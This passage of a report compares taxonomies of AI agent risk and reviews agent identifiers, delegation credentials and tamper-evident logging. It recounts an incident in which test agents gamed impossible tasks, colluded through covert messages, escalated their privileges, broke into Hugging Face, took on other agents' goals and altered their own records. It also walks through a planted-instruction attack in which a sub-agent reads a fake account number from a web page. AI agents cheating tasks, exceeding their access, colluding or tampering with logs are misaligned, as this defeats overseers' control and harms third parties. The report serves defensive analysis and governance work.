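The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the categories, because two detailed reports describe it and nobody designed a catalogue around it. The table shows one reasonable way to classify each step, though others are defensible.

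| Step | OWASP | Microsoft | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with impossible tasks look for ways to cheat | Rogue agents | Appears only as an effect, "agent misalignment" | Outside its scope, since one agent could do this alone |
| They leave one another messages on a server meant for installing software | Rogue agents, tool misuse | Insufficient isolation | Collusion |
| They exploit the server to get administrator rights and internet access | Privilege abuse, tool misuse | Insufficient isolation, incorrect permissions | Mostly outside its scope |
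| They take on goals from other agents | Goal hijack | Goal hijacking | Emergent agency |
| They break into Hugging Face, using leaked credentials and unknown software flaws | Privilege abuse, rogue agents | Appears only as an effect, "impact outside intended environment" | Collusion, emergent agency |
| Some alter their own records | Rogue agents | Insufficient transparency and accountability | Information asymmetries |
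| OpenAI's staff miss or misjudge the warnings | No close entry | No close entry | No close entry |

The catalogues come closest to agreeing on the risk that agents will take on one another's goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that sought to run code on Hugging Face's system, reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OWASP and Microsoft both have an entry for redirected goals, but they wrote it with a hostile outsider in mind, whereas the pressure in this incident came from another agent being tested.

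OWASP's list splits the break-in between two entries, and the attack on the server fits two entries about equally well. Anyone who counted incidents by entry could therefore count the same event twice. The "rogue agents" entry covers four of the seven steps, even though those four call for quite different precautions. For example, giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible might reduce cheating but would not protect their records from tampering.

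Microsoft's catalogue, by Bryan and colleagues, has no failure mode for an agent that attacks a third party, though its separate list of the possible effects of failures includes impact outside the intended environment. Threat modelling starts from a system that somebody wants to protect, and Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's system.

None of the three catalogues has a good place for the staff's response, though that response largely explains why the incident got so far. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does have one. It sorts the security failures of agents into nine classes, including *governance failure*, which includes cases where missing incident response lets a weakness persist.

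OpenAI's analysis lists four patterns of misaligned behaviour: gaming the reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. None of the three catalogues has a separate entry for persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, although it contributed heavily to the incident. All four patterns describe what the agents did, so a reader relying on this list alone would also miss how people contributed to the failure.

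Sorting the attack by cause is not much easier. Under the MIT repository's causal taxonomy, a coder would have to say whether it came before or after deployment, but one of the two models involved was still unreleased and the other was already on the market. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) more simply classifies risks by whether they originate with the user, the environment or the agent. This attack clearly originated with the agents. But the agent category in *JANUS* is about mishandling vague or imperfect requests, for instance by making a wrong assumption, whereas many of these agents recognised that they were going beyond their task.

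### Would two readers choose the same entry?

Even a single entry, such as the OWASP list's "rogue agents", can be read in different ways. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious". The identity-management company Auth0 describes them as compromised agents that leave their intended scope. Nobody had compromised OpenAI's agents, so a reader of Auth0's summary might reasonably exclude that incident from the entry. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work on the list, write about misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, which fits the incident well.

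There is a standard way to measure this problem. Several people classify the same incidents without consulting one another, and a researcher compares their answers. Raw agreement is misleading because people sometimes agree by luck, particularly if one category is very common. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure for two readers, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

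Suppose two readers choose the same entry for 60 of 100 incidents, and chance alone would have produced 20 matches. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Most of the checks that catalogue authors describe do not test whether two careful readers would put the same incident in the same category. OWASP's review board assessed whether experts found the list sound. The 26 workers who tried out the taxonomy by La Malfa and colleagues rated how easy it was to use. Until someone shows that readers classify incidents consistently with a given catalogue, small differences between its categories in incident counts may reflect who did the classifying.

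### Eleven frameworks without a match

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, lists 10 categories of risk and 70 subcategories. It compares eight of the categories with 18 outside frameworks, including laws, technical standards and research catalogues, and records each pairing as a close match, a weaker match or no match.

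Five frameworks had a close match for the category for agents, two had a weaker one and 11 had none. Bias and privacy each had close matches in 12 frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents came into wide use in roughly 18 months.

Environmental impact had only four close matches, so the counts alone do not show that agents are unusually neglected. It is more informative to look at which frameworks match. The close matches for agents include OWASP's list and two other frameworks written specifically for agents. The EU's AI Act is only a weaker match, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is not a match. An auditor would therefore have to look beyond those two for most of the risks that agents add.

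The comparison also has an odd blank. Eticas's agent category includes failures among groups of agents, and the MIT repository has a category for multi-agent risks, yet the comparison shows no match between them. Eticas's own auditors made these judgements by hand, and the company calls them tentative. A blank may mean that a framework ignores agents, or only that the auditors did not consider an entry close enough. (The paper also states that every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later, although its table gives a close match to a catalogue called AIR 2024.)

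Eticas compared other frameworks with its own list of risks, which cannot reveal a risk missing from that list. It therefore also ran one comparison in the opposite direction, checking whether its list covered the 12 risk areas in a US government profile for generative AI. The list fully covered seven, partly covered four and missed intellectual property. Other catalogue makers could usefully run the same test.

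### From a name to a test

Galdon Clavell and colleagues' main complaint is that most catalogues name risks without giving auditors a procedure, a measurement and a threshold for concern. Their worked example, the leaking of personal information, uses published results for an early version of GPT-4. Researchers put people's email addresses in the model's prompt and then tried to extract them. The model revealed none when simply asked, but it revealed an address in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model doing so, and in 84% after seeing three.

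The average is 45%, but Eticas grades the model on its worst result, which earns an E, the lowest grade. This makes sense for security, because an attacker will use the method that works. But the paper demonstrates the full procedure only for parts of privacy and bias. It does not yet have an equivalent worked example for agents, so for them the taxonomy is still closer to the kind of list its creators criticise.

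Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, turned a taxonomy into tests of agents. They built 157 sequences of requests in a simulated office, drawing the risks partly from the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. In a typical sequence, a user first asks the agent for harmless edits to files, then for a dangerous one, such as weakening an approval rule. The agent fails only if the file ends up in an unsafe state. Checking the file matters because an agent can write a reassuring reply and make the dangerous change anyway.

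Across nine models, the agents failed in 44.4% of the cases judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate (20.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest (92.9%). Among the scenario categories, "loss of control" had the highest failure rate (93.3%).

In the tests behind that last figure, the agent makes a dangerous change because a user asks for it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents did things that no human had asked for. Both might be called "loss of control", but we can infer little about the second from a high failure rate in the first. Slattery and colleagues warn of this confusion, in which people use one name for different risks or different names for the same risk.

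### From categories to risk tiers

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* turns categories into scores, which can help a company with 50 agents decide which to examine first. A user identifies the agent as one of seven types, such as a coding assistant or a trading agent, then scores it from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions. These include how many people a failure could affect, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and how sensitive its data is. The result is a low, medium or high risk tier. The recommended controls for the low tier are basics such as documentation and audit logs. The medium tier adds measures such as a kill switch, and the high tier adds outside validation.

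An agent is in the high tier if it has even one score of 3 or the highest of the five levels of autonomy. The purchasing agent would qualify because it can carry out a full transaction. The rule is meant to prevent averaging from hiding a serious risk.

The framework also averages the scores, supposedly to separate low from medium risk, but under the published rules the average has no effect. An agent is in the low tier only if it scores 1 on everything, and any score of 2 already makes it medium, whatever the average.

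The larger problem is that ordinary features, such as long-term memory and access to another company's systems, score a 3. An assistant that remembers a user's meeting preferences would be in the same tier as an agent that directs many other agents. The caution is understandable, but if nearly all of a company's useful agents fall in the top tier, the tiers don't help it decide which to examine first.

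A group of agents takes the highest tier of any member, so two low-tier agents still count as low-tier when a company connects them. This rule overlooks risks that arise only from the connection. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a guide for organisations that control all the agents involved, says, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It describes six ways such groups can fail, including unreliable results that spread from one agent to the next.

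ARC takes its 12 dimensions from existing frameworks and illustrates the scoring with an example. Neither shows whether the tiers predict incidents. A company could test this by scoring its agents in advance and later checking whether those in the high tier had caused more or worse incidents.

### Which risks have evidence behind them?

Chen and colleagues examined the evidence in research on agent security up to March 2026. The 50 papers they reviewed include 15 empirical studies (such as audits and red-team exercises), 11 working prototypes and 10 benchmarks. Only three papers offer formal models, and one draws on experience of running agents in practice. Thirty-seven are preprints, and Chen and colleagues treat a claim that appears in only one preprint as provisional.

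The research is also lopsided. Seventeen papers study hostile content reaching an agent, but only two study the registries and supply chains through which agents get their components. Eleven of the 12 defences that the review compares in detail control the use of tools, and none of the 12 explicitly protects an agent's memory, though memory poisoning is a documented attack. None of the 10 benchmarks measures how long a system takes to recover from a successful attack.

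Incidents and experiments since then have filled some gaps. The next table sets out the best support for the main categories.

| Risk | Best support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | More than 270,000 attempts on 13 models in a public contest | Contest rates are not rates in everyday use |
| Poisoned memory | An experiment on an email assistant, then red-team attacks on deployed agents | The experiment was small, and Microsoft gives frequencies only in words |
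| Malicious components | 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw | A count of plugins does not give the number of victims |
| Agents exceeding their task | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute | They happened in cybersecurity tests with safeguards off |
| Unsafe teamwork | Controlled comparisons of teams with single agents | The tasks were simulated |
| Collusion and market crashes | German petrol prices, the 2010 flash crash | The programs were much simpler than today's agents |
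| Loss of workers' skills | Older research on automation, generated scenarios | The scenarios cannot show that agents are causing it |
| Bias spread across many employers | Argument from mechanism | The hiring agent is hypothetical |
| Loss of collective self-government | Argument from mechanism | No observed case with agents |

Evidence for one predicted risk appeared quickly. OWASP put tampered components on its list in December 2025, and OpenClaw came out the next month. Microsoft reports that malicious plugins for OpenClaw included programs that stole credentials while posing as trading bots.

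Of the risks in the catalogues, the risk that agents will exceed their task has shifted most from argument to observation, and it is now hard to dismiss as speculation. In 2023, the evidence was largely a computer game and what language models wrote about their aims. By the end of August 2026, investigators could read the reasoning of hundreds of agents that had joined a real attack.

There has been no comparable change in the last two rows. More red-team exercises would not help, because neither harm shows up in a test of a single system.

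### One catalogue or several?

Slattery and colleagues argue for a shared structure. If one catalogue uses "privacy" to mean a model leaking its training data and another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance, two regulators can wrongly believe they agree. Shared terms also let researchers combine their results. An EU–US roadmap for trustworthy AI called common terminology essential for making different systems of risk management work together.

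Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that no single catalogue can serve every purpose. A researcher benefits from a comprehensive list, a developer from one that follows the stages of building a system, and a policymaker from one organised by principles. An auditor needs few enough categories for one team to remember and test. They say the MIT repository has many hundreds of entries, which would overwhelm an auditor planning a test, and lists causes, mechanisms and harms side by side. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face exercise supports it. The catalogue of multi-agent risks explains the collusion in that exercise well but helps little with permissions, and the reverse is true of the security catalogues.

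The two positions are easier to reconcile for incidents than for risks in general. People who report an incident could record the same basic facts every time: what the agent had been told to do, what it did, what access it used, who was harmed and who noticed. Each user of the reports could then classify those facts using the catalogue that suited their work, and reclassify them when the catalogue changed. For the misdirected payment, a security team might file the planted notice under goal hijack, while a researcher studying groups of agents might look at the summary that carried the false account number.

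Someone would still have to translate between catalogues. Eticas does this by giving each risk a permanent identifier and labelling its links to other frameworks as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. These labels are more accurate than a yes or no, because entries in different catalogues rarely mean exactly the same thing. They are also judgements, as the blank between Eticas's agent category and the MIT repository shows, so the people who assign them should publish their reasons and let others try the same comparison.

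## How could an agent be identified?

People can name an agent in an incident report only if someone can identify it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare their records before they knew whose agents had broken in. A supplier that receives an online order may not even know that an agent placed it. An *agent identifier* is a mark or credential that shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, or which agent it is.

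### Three design choices

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues describe three choices that anyone designing an identifier has to make.

The form of an identifier can depend on the output it marks. An image could carry a watermark, though a determined user may easily remove it. A request to another company's software could carry the identifier in its *header*, the part of a web request that describes the request and its sender. The designer could also mark only important outputs, such as purchases or requests for a large amount of computing power. The purchasing agent's payment would then carry an identifier, but its sub-agent's visit to the page with the planted notice might not.

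When an agent makes a payment, its identifier could be visible to the bank, the supplier, the company that provides the payment software, or any combination of them. Other agents may need to see it too, if anyone is to spot problems that arise among groups of agents.

An identifier may show only that some agent is present, which is enough to warn people that they are dealing with a machine or to count how often agents make payments. An identifier for one particular agent also lets an investigator trace a complaint to that agent and the people responsible for it. This kind may need cryptographic protection to prevent copying.

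### What goes on an agent card

An identifier can come with further information, which Chan and colleagues call an *agent card*. The table shows the contents they suggest and how a card for the purchasing agent might look.

| Subject | Possible contents | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying system | Test results, past incidents, the model and other components it depends on | The model's name, and how often planted instructions hijacked it in tests |
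| This particular agent | Who or what started it, its goal, tools, permissions and lifetime, how many people it can affect, how easily people can oversee it | An employee started it to reorder supplies; it can browse, order and pay |
| The people and companies involved | User, developers, compute provider, others the agent has dealt with | The firm, the software company, the model's developer |

A service could use the card to turn away agents that fall short of a security standard. A regulator that receives complaints about a scam could match the identifier on the payments to a card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

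Chan and colleagues suggest recording both the goal the user gave and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. Comparing the two could expose some hijacked agents, but probably not this one, because it still bought the right supplies. A fuller card is more intrusive and takes more work to compile and interpret, so they recommend asking for more detail when an agent's activity is riskier.

### An ID for each running copy

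*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each *instance* of a system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. Similarly, a tail number identifies a single aircraft and lets a regulator find its maintenance history and information about others of the same model.

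The ID would consist of a unique identifier and some *attributes*, either included or linked. The attributes the paper suggests for a first version are the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or that it created.

Opening a new chat creates a new instance with its own ID, while a reopened chat should probably keep its old ID. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and then continues from both, each branch needs its own ID with a link to the original. A user can get around this tracking by copying the old conversation into a new chat.

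The links matter most for sub-agents. In the paper's example, a scammer's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, to phone victims. The telephone company stores the sub-agent's ID with each call record. After victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers and follow the links back to the scammer. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that do not issue IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without one.

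An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a trusted issuer's name, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. Preventing the reuse of a genuine ID requires a secure link between the ID and each of the agent's outputs. A genuine ID may also contain wrong information. As of April 2024, for instance, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

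The paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. It also argues that services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make.

### Linking agents to people, and checking claims about them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats IDs as one of nine kinds of *agent infrastructure*, meaning shared systems outside an agent that shape how it interacts with others. If training an agent to behave well is like teaching people to drive, infrastructure is like traffic lights and roundabouts. The other eight kinds, two of which directly concern identification, include separate channels for agent traffic, common languages for agents, ways to report incidents, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

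*Identity binding* means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. A car's number plate works this way, since a passer-by can note the number but usually needs the authorities to find the owner. Binding makes it harder for one person to pose as many people, and gives anyone harmed by an agent someone to hold responsible.

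*Certification* means having someone vouch for a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information afterwards. The history of website certification is discouraging. A company called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A certificate for an agent can also go out of date quickly. If an auditor certifies that nobody has hijacked an agent, that may stop being true as soon as the agent reads another web page.

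Another problem is that an ID is useful only if the other side recognises it. Suppliers have little reason to check for IDs while few agents carry them, and deployers have little reason to issue IDs while few suppliers check for them. Some other infrastructure avoids this problem; for example, a company can benefit from a way to undo its own agents' mistakes even if no other company has one.

### Signing a web request

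Web requests already have a header that names the software sending them, but any program can put any name there. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes new headers stating an agent's identity, its user and its purpose, and recommends signing them to prevent impersonation.

A technical standard called HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421, gives a general method for signing parts of a web request. A newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, applies it to automated visitors. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for handling consent and payment when agents use websites, outlines how Web Bot Auth works. In the purchasing example, the steps would be:

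1. The software company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the *public key*, which can check signatures but cannot make them, at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request, the company's software selects the parts to sign, such as the address of the supplier's website and the time, and computes a signature over them with the private key.
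3. The software adds the signature to the request, along with a list of the signed parts, the company's web address, and a short code that identifies the key.
4. The supplier's website gets the public key from the software company's site, or uses a copy it has already stored.
5. The supplier's website checks the signature against the request it received. The check fails if somebody has changed a signed part or used a different private key.

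An expiry time stops an attacker from reusing a copy of a signed request much later. However, the signature protects only the listed parts of the request. If these leave out the body, which usually contains the details of an order, someone who handles the request in transit could change the quantity ordered and the signature would still pass the check.

The supplier would learn from the signature that the software company's system sent the order. If the order caused trouble, the supplier would know whom to contact or block. But the signature would not identify the firm or the employee, or reveal the €2,000 limit. It would also not prove that an AI model was involved, because an ordinary script can use an agent's valid identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

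The sub-agent's earlier visit would look much the same as the main agent's order, unless the software company used separate keys or added another label. If a different company ran the sub-agent, the visit would carry that company's signature, and the two signatures would not connect the visit to the order.

### Showing who gave permission

Agents often log in or browse as if they were their users, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation. If an agent ordered supplies for an employee this way, the supplier's records would show that the employee placed the order. Part of the cause is OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another without sharing a password. It was designed for human users. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when OAuth is applied unchanged to agents, an agent either reuses its user's credential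 or gets a permanent key with far too much access.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose an extension of OAuth and of OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in to one service through another. They use separate *tokens*, pieces of signed data that a program can check, for the user, the agent and the authority that the user grants:

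1. The employee signs in to an identity provider, such as the firm's own login system. The provider issues a *user ID token*, which shows who the employee is.
2. The employee registers the agent with the provider, or the software company does this automatically. The agent gets an *agent-ID token*, which can hold anything from a bare identifier to a full description of its abilities and limits.
3. The employee signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and for how long. The reference can be a *hash*, a short code computed from a token's contents, so that nobody can swap in a different agent's token unnoticed.
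4. The agent presents its credentials to the supplier. The supplier checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together and are still valid, and compares the order with the stated limits.

This would tell the supplier a good deal more than a signed request:

| What the supplier wants to know | Signed request | Authenticated delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | The software company | The software company, if the agent-ID token names it |
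| Whom is it acting for? | Unknown, apart from any name given in the order | The employee, as confirmed by the identity provider |
| What may it do? | Unknown | Order supplies for under €2,000, until a given date |
| Is a sub-agent acting? | Unknown, unless the company labels it | Yes, if the sub-agent has its own tokens |

Another method needs no signature from the user. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to a server, which returns a new token that names the agent and the user separately. *AI Identity* calls this an "on-behalf-of" flow, and it also stops the agent from impersonating the user.

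Specifying what an agent is permitted to do is harder than signing the permission. South and colleagues do not think a language model can reliably enforce a rule written in ordinary language, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" is ambiguous and an attacker may trick the model. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into strict rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. The most dependable rules limit resources, such as which files an agent can open or which accounts it can pay, because software can check these even if somebody has hijacked the agent.

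In the purchasing example, a rule restricting payment to confirmed accounts would have stopped the fraud if the bank had enforced it, but the €2,000 limit would not have. South and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme sometimes depends on outsiders to apply the rules. A supplier that wants a sale has a reason not to enforce a customer's budget.

The supplier also does not need to see the budget. If it knows that the agent can spend €2,000, it has less reason to offer the supplies for €1,500. South and colleagues describe another kind of credential, the *verifiable credential*, which lets its holder reveal only some of its contents. With one, the agent could prove to the supplier that it may place orders, and show the spending limit only to the bank.

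South and colleagues' main scheme has other drawbacks. A user may have to sign in separately for each service the agent visits, and the identity provider can track the agent's activity across services. They illustrate the design with worked scenarios but do not test it on deployed agents.

### When a sub-agent acts

A sub-agent that only compares prices should not receive permission to pay. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension, would require that each agent pass on no more authority than it has. The recipient of the credential would check every delegation back to the person who made the first one. The supplier could then see that the sub-agent was only allowed to read prices, and would reject an order from it.

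Existing tokens are poorly suited to this when the agents and services belong to different organisations. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, an IETF draft proposal from August 2026, explains that the rule against exceeding earlier permissions is often just the policy of the company issuing the tokens. An outsider cannot confirm from the token that the company followed this rule, so the supplier would have to trust the software company.

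South and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution for agents that communicate in ordinary language. The agent receiving a task restates its permissions as strict rules, and the user or the first agent approves them before work begins. This leaves a record of what each side understood, but the first agent's approval offers little protection if somebody has already hijacked that agent.

Even a perfect chain of permissions would not have stopped the misdirected payment. The false account number travelled in the opposite direction to authority, which passes from the employee to the agent to the sub-agent. Catching it would have required a record of where the number came from, which the agents' credentials do not provide.

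### Where the standards stand

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. They also asked how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They planned to build on existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, and eventually publish a practical guide.

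The project covers agents within organisations and for now excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the firm control its own purchasing agent, but it would do little to help a supplier dealing with a stranger's agent.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published an overview of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI". In a blog post based on the comments, NIST warned companies against returning to outdated security practices in the rush to deploy agents. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity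 Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on several parts of the problem. Web Bot Auth is among the furthest along. An IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026 as a document intended to become a standard, though adoption comes well before final approval.

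OAuth's identifiers for applications do not clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. This mattered less when every copy did much the same thing, but the proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* depends on telling copies apart. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the OAuth group discussed this old ambiguity at the IETF's November meeting, in a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identity for programs running across several systems.

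Another session in November, called AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do on people's behalf across several services. The IETF had declined a request for a session of that name in July, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let an investigator reconstruct the whole path from a user's intention to an agent's action.

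There are many other proposals. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, notes that two unrelated ones are both called AAuth. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), whose authors include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, would let an outside service give agents access without an administrator setting up each one. It covers agents that act on their own behalf but not those that act for a user, so it would not apply to the purchasing agent. Anyone can submit a draft like this, and it has no formal standing. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, points out that even discussion by the OAuth group does not amount to acceptance.

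### Knowing who an agent is, and what it may do

South and colleagues separate *authentication*, which confirms an identity, from *authorization*, which determines what that identity may do. Flanagan makes the same distinction in her account of the November meeting. Knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to grant it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission without receiving the name of the person who gave it.

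A hypothetical case from South and colleagues shows what can happen when a service has information about whom an agent represents but not about what the agent can do. A doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as if it had all the doctor's abilities. The patient's file includes a video, which the agent cannot process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. An agent-ID token listing the agent's limits would have allowed the portal to ask for a human to review the video.

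### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

Many tokens work for whoever holds them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used leaked credentials, among other methods. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Under the proposals for agents, a delegation token can expire quickly, and the user can revoke it. OIDC-A also recommends that agents prove their identity using a private key that they never send to anyone, rather than a shared password.

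A stolen ID can also lead investigators to the wrong person. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that users could be falsely accused if they lack the expertise to show that somebody misused their ID, and says an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

A fraudster who can hijack an agent has no need to steal credentials, because the agent's own signatures and tokens are genuine.

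### Agents that declare nothing

*FP-Agent* (2026) observes that signing is voluntary, so it does not help a website recognise agents whose operators do not sign. The website can instead look for traits that distinguish agents' traffic. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examined six web agents and found that they increasingly imitate human browsing but can still be detected. One of them, Browser Use, broke a rule about the headers that describe where a request comes from in 89% of its requests, while people's browsers and ordinary bots did not break it. All six also varied the order of their headers, whereas a browser operated by a person keeps the order fixed.

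These signs may not last, because a developer who wants an agent to pass as human can remove them. Another of the six, Skyvern, already looked much like a real browser except for the order of its headers. At most, these fingerprints show which product is probably visiting, not who is using it or what that person has authorised.

Agents that are breaking rules are the least likely to identify themselves. If OpenAI's network had signed all outgoing traffic from its tests, Hugging Face might have traced the July attack in much less than nine days. But the agents had got around the restrictions on their internet access, and traffic that bypassed the network's controls could have gone out unsigned.

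In November 2025, the second key update to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, noted that there was little evidence of how such measures work at scale. Work since then has mostly produced designs, drafts and ways of detecting agents that don't identify themselves. It would be more useful to run a trial in which several deployers and websites adopt the same identifiers, and to measure how often the websites check them, how often the websites blame the wrong agent, and whether investigators find the responsible person sooner.

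## What should be logged, and what can the logs establish?

The bank could use an identifier to find out whose agent made the misdirected payment, but not why the agent chose that account. To find out why, an investigator needs an *activity log*, a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions.

### What goes into a log

Chan and colleagues suggest in *Visibility into AI Agents* that separate logs could cover tool use, written reasoning, self-criticism and memory. A log can also record which sub-agents an agent starts, how long it has run, how much computing power it has used and whether anybody has updated the model.

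A program outside the agent can write the log. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded 220 failed runs by placing a small program between the agents and their language models. It copied the requests, the responses and the tool interactions that followed, without changing the agents' code.

A deployer might keep only summaries or samples of an agent's activity, while a regulator might demand a complete record for an agent in a high-risk setting. More detailed logs cost more to store and analyse, and reveal more about the user. One compromise, as with identifiers, is to log only significant actions, but people often can't tell which actions were significant until later. For example, a log of the purchase that left out the sub-agent's visit to a web page would not show how the fraud began.

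Text logs may not be enough to explain the failures of agents that operate a screen or act through a physical or simulated body. *Fine-MFA* (2026) sorted 270 real failures of such agents and judged that 125 could be explained from text alone, while the other 145 also required images. Storing images makes the logs large, since the median run by a screen-using agent contained 155 different images.

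A tool provider can log only its own part of a task, so Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's log to be better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, and the provider's for understanding the effects of the tool itself. Providers also have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse.

Some facts may be missing from the deployer's log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that browser snapshots may not show whether somebody agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They want developers to record details of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. After the misdirected payment, the bank could confirm which account received the money, and the website's operator might be able to find out who posted the notice and when it appeared.

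### The purchase as a log

A short log of the purchase might look like this:

| No. | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Asks for supplies for under €2,000 |
| 2 | Main agent | Starts a sub-agent, with a browser as its only tool, to find the best offer and the payment details |
| 3 | Sub-agent | Opens the supplier's page |
| 4 | Browser | Returns the page's full text, including a notice of a new account ending in 4471 |
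| 5 | Sub-agent | Reports an offer of €1,840, payable to the account ending in 4471 |
| 6 | Main agent | Reasons that the price is within the limit and the order can go ahead |
| 7 | Main agent | Calls the payment tool with €1,840 and the account ending in 4471 |
| 8 | Payment tool | Confirms the payment |
| 9 | Main agent | Saves the account number in its memory for future orders |

An investigator can trace the account number to the entry where it first appears. Here that is the web page in entry 4, which points to a *planted instruction*. If the employee had typed the number in entry 1, the payment would be a *user's mistake*. If the page had given the supplier's usual account and the sub-agent had reported a different one in entry 5, the cause would be a *model's error*.

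Entry 4 therefore matters most, but a deployer may be tempted not to store it, because web pages are long and mostly irrelevant. Without it, the log from entry 5 onwards would look the same whether the agent had followed a planted instruction or invented the account number. Even with it, the log cannot show that the notice was fraudulent, since suppliers do sometimes change banks, and somebody would have to ask the supplier.

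### Making later changes visible

A software company that feared a lawsuit might want to edit entry 4. A *hash chain* can make such changes detectable, because any edit to a text also changes its hash, the short code computed from it. The code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is entry number n, hₙ is its code, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text together. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. The next table shows a chain of three entries with invented four-character codes. (SHA-256, a common hash function, produces codes of 64 characters, and finding two texts with the same code is practically impossible.)

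| Entry | Input to the hash function | Code |
|---|---|---|
| e₁: the page gives the account ending in 4471 | 0000 and e₁ | 9c1e |
| e₂: the sub-agent reports that account | 9c1e and e₂ | 52b7 |
| e₃: the main agent pays that account | 52b7 and e₃ | e08d |

If the company changes e₁ to show the supplier's usual account, the first code will no longer be 9c1e, so the second and third codes will change too. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a final code other than e08d and know that somebody has altered the log.

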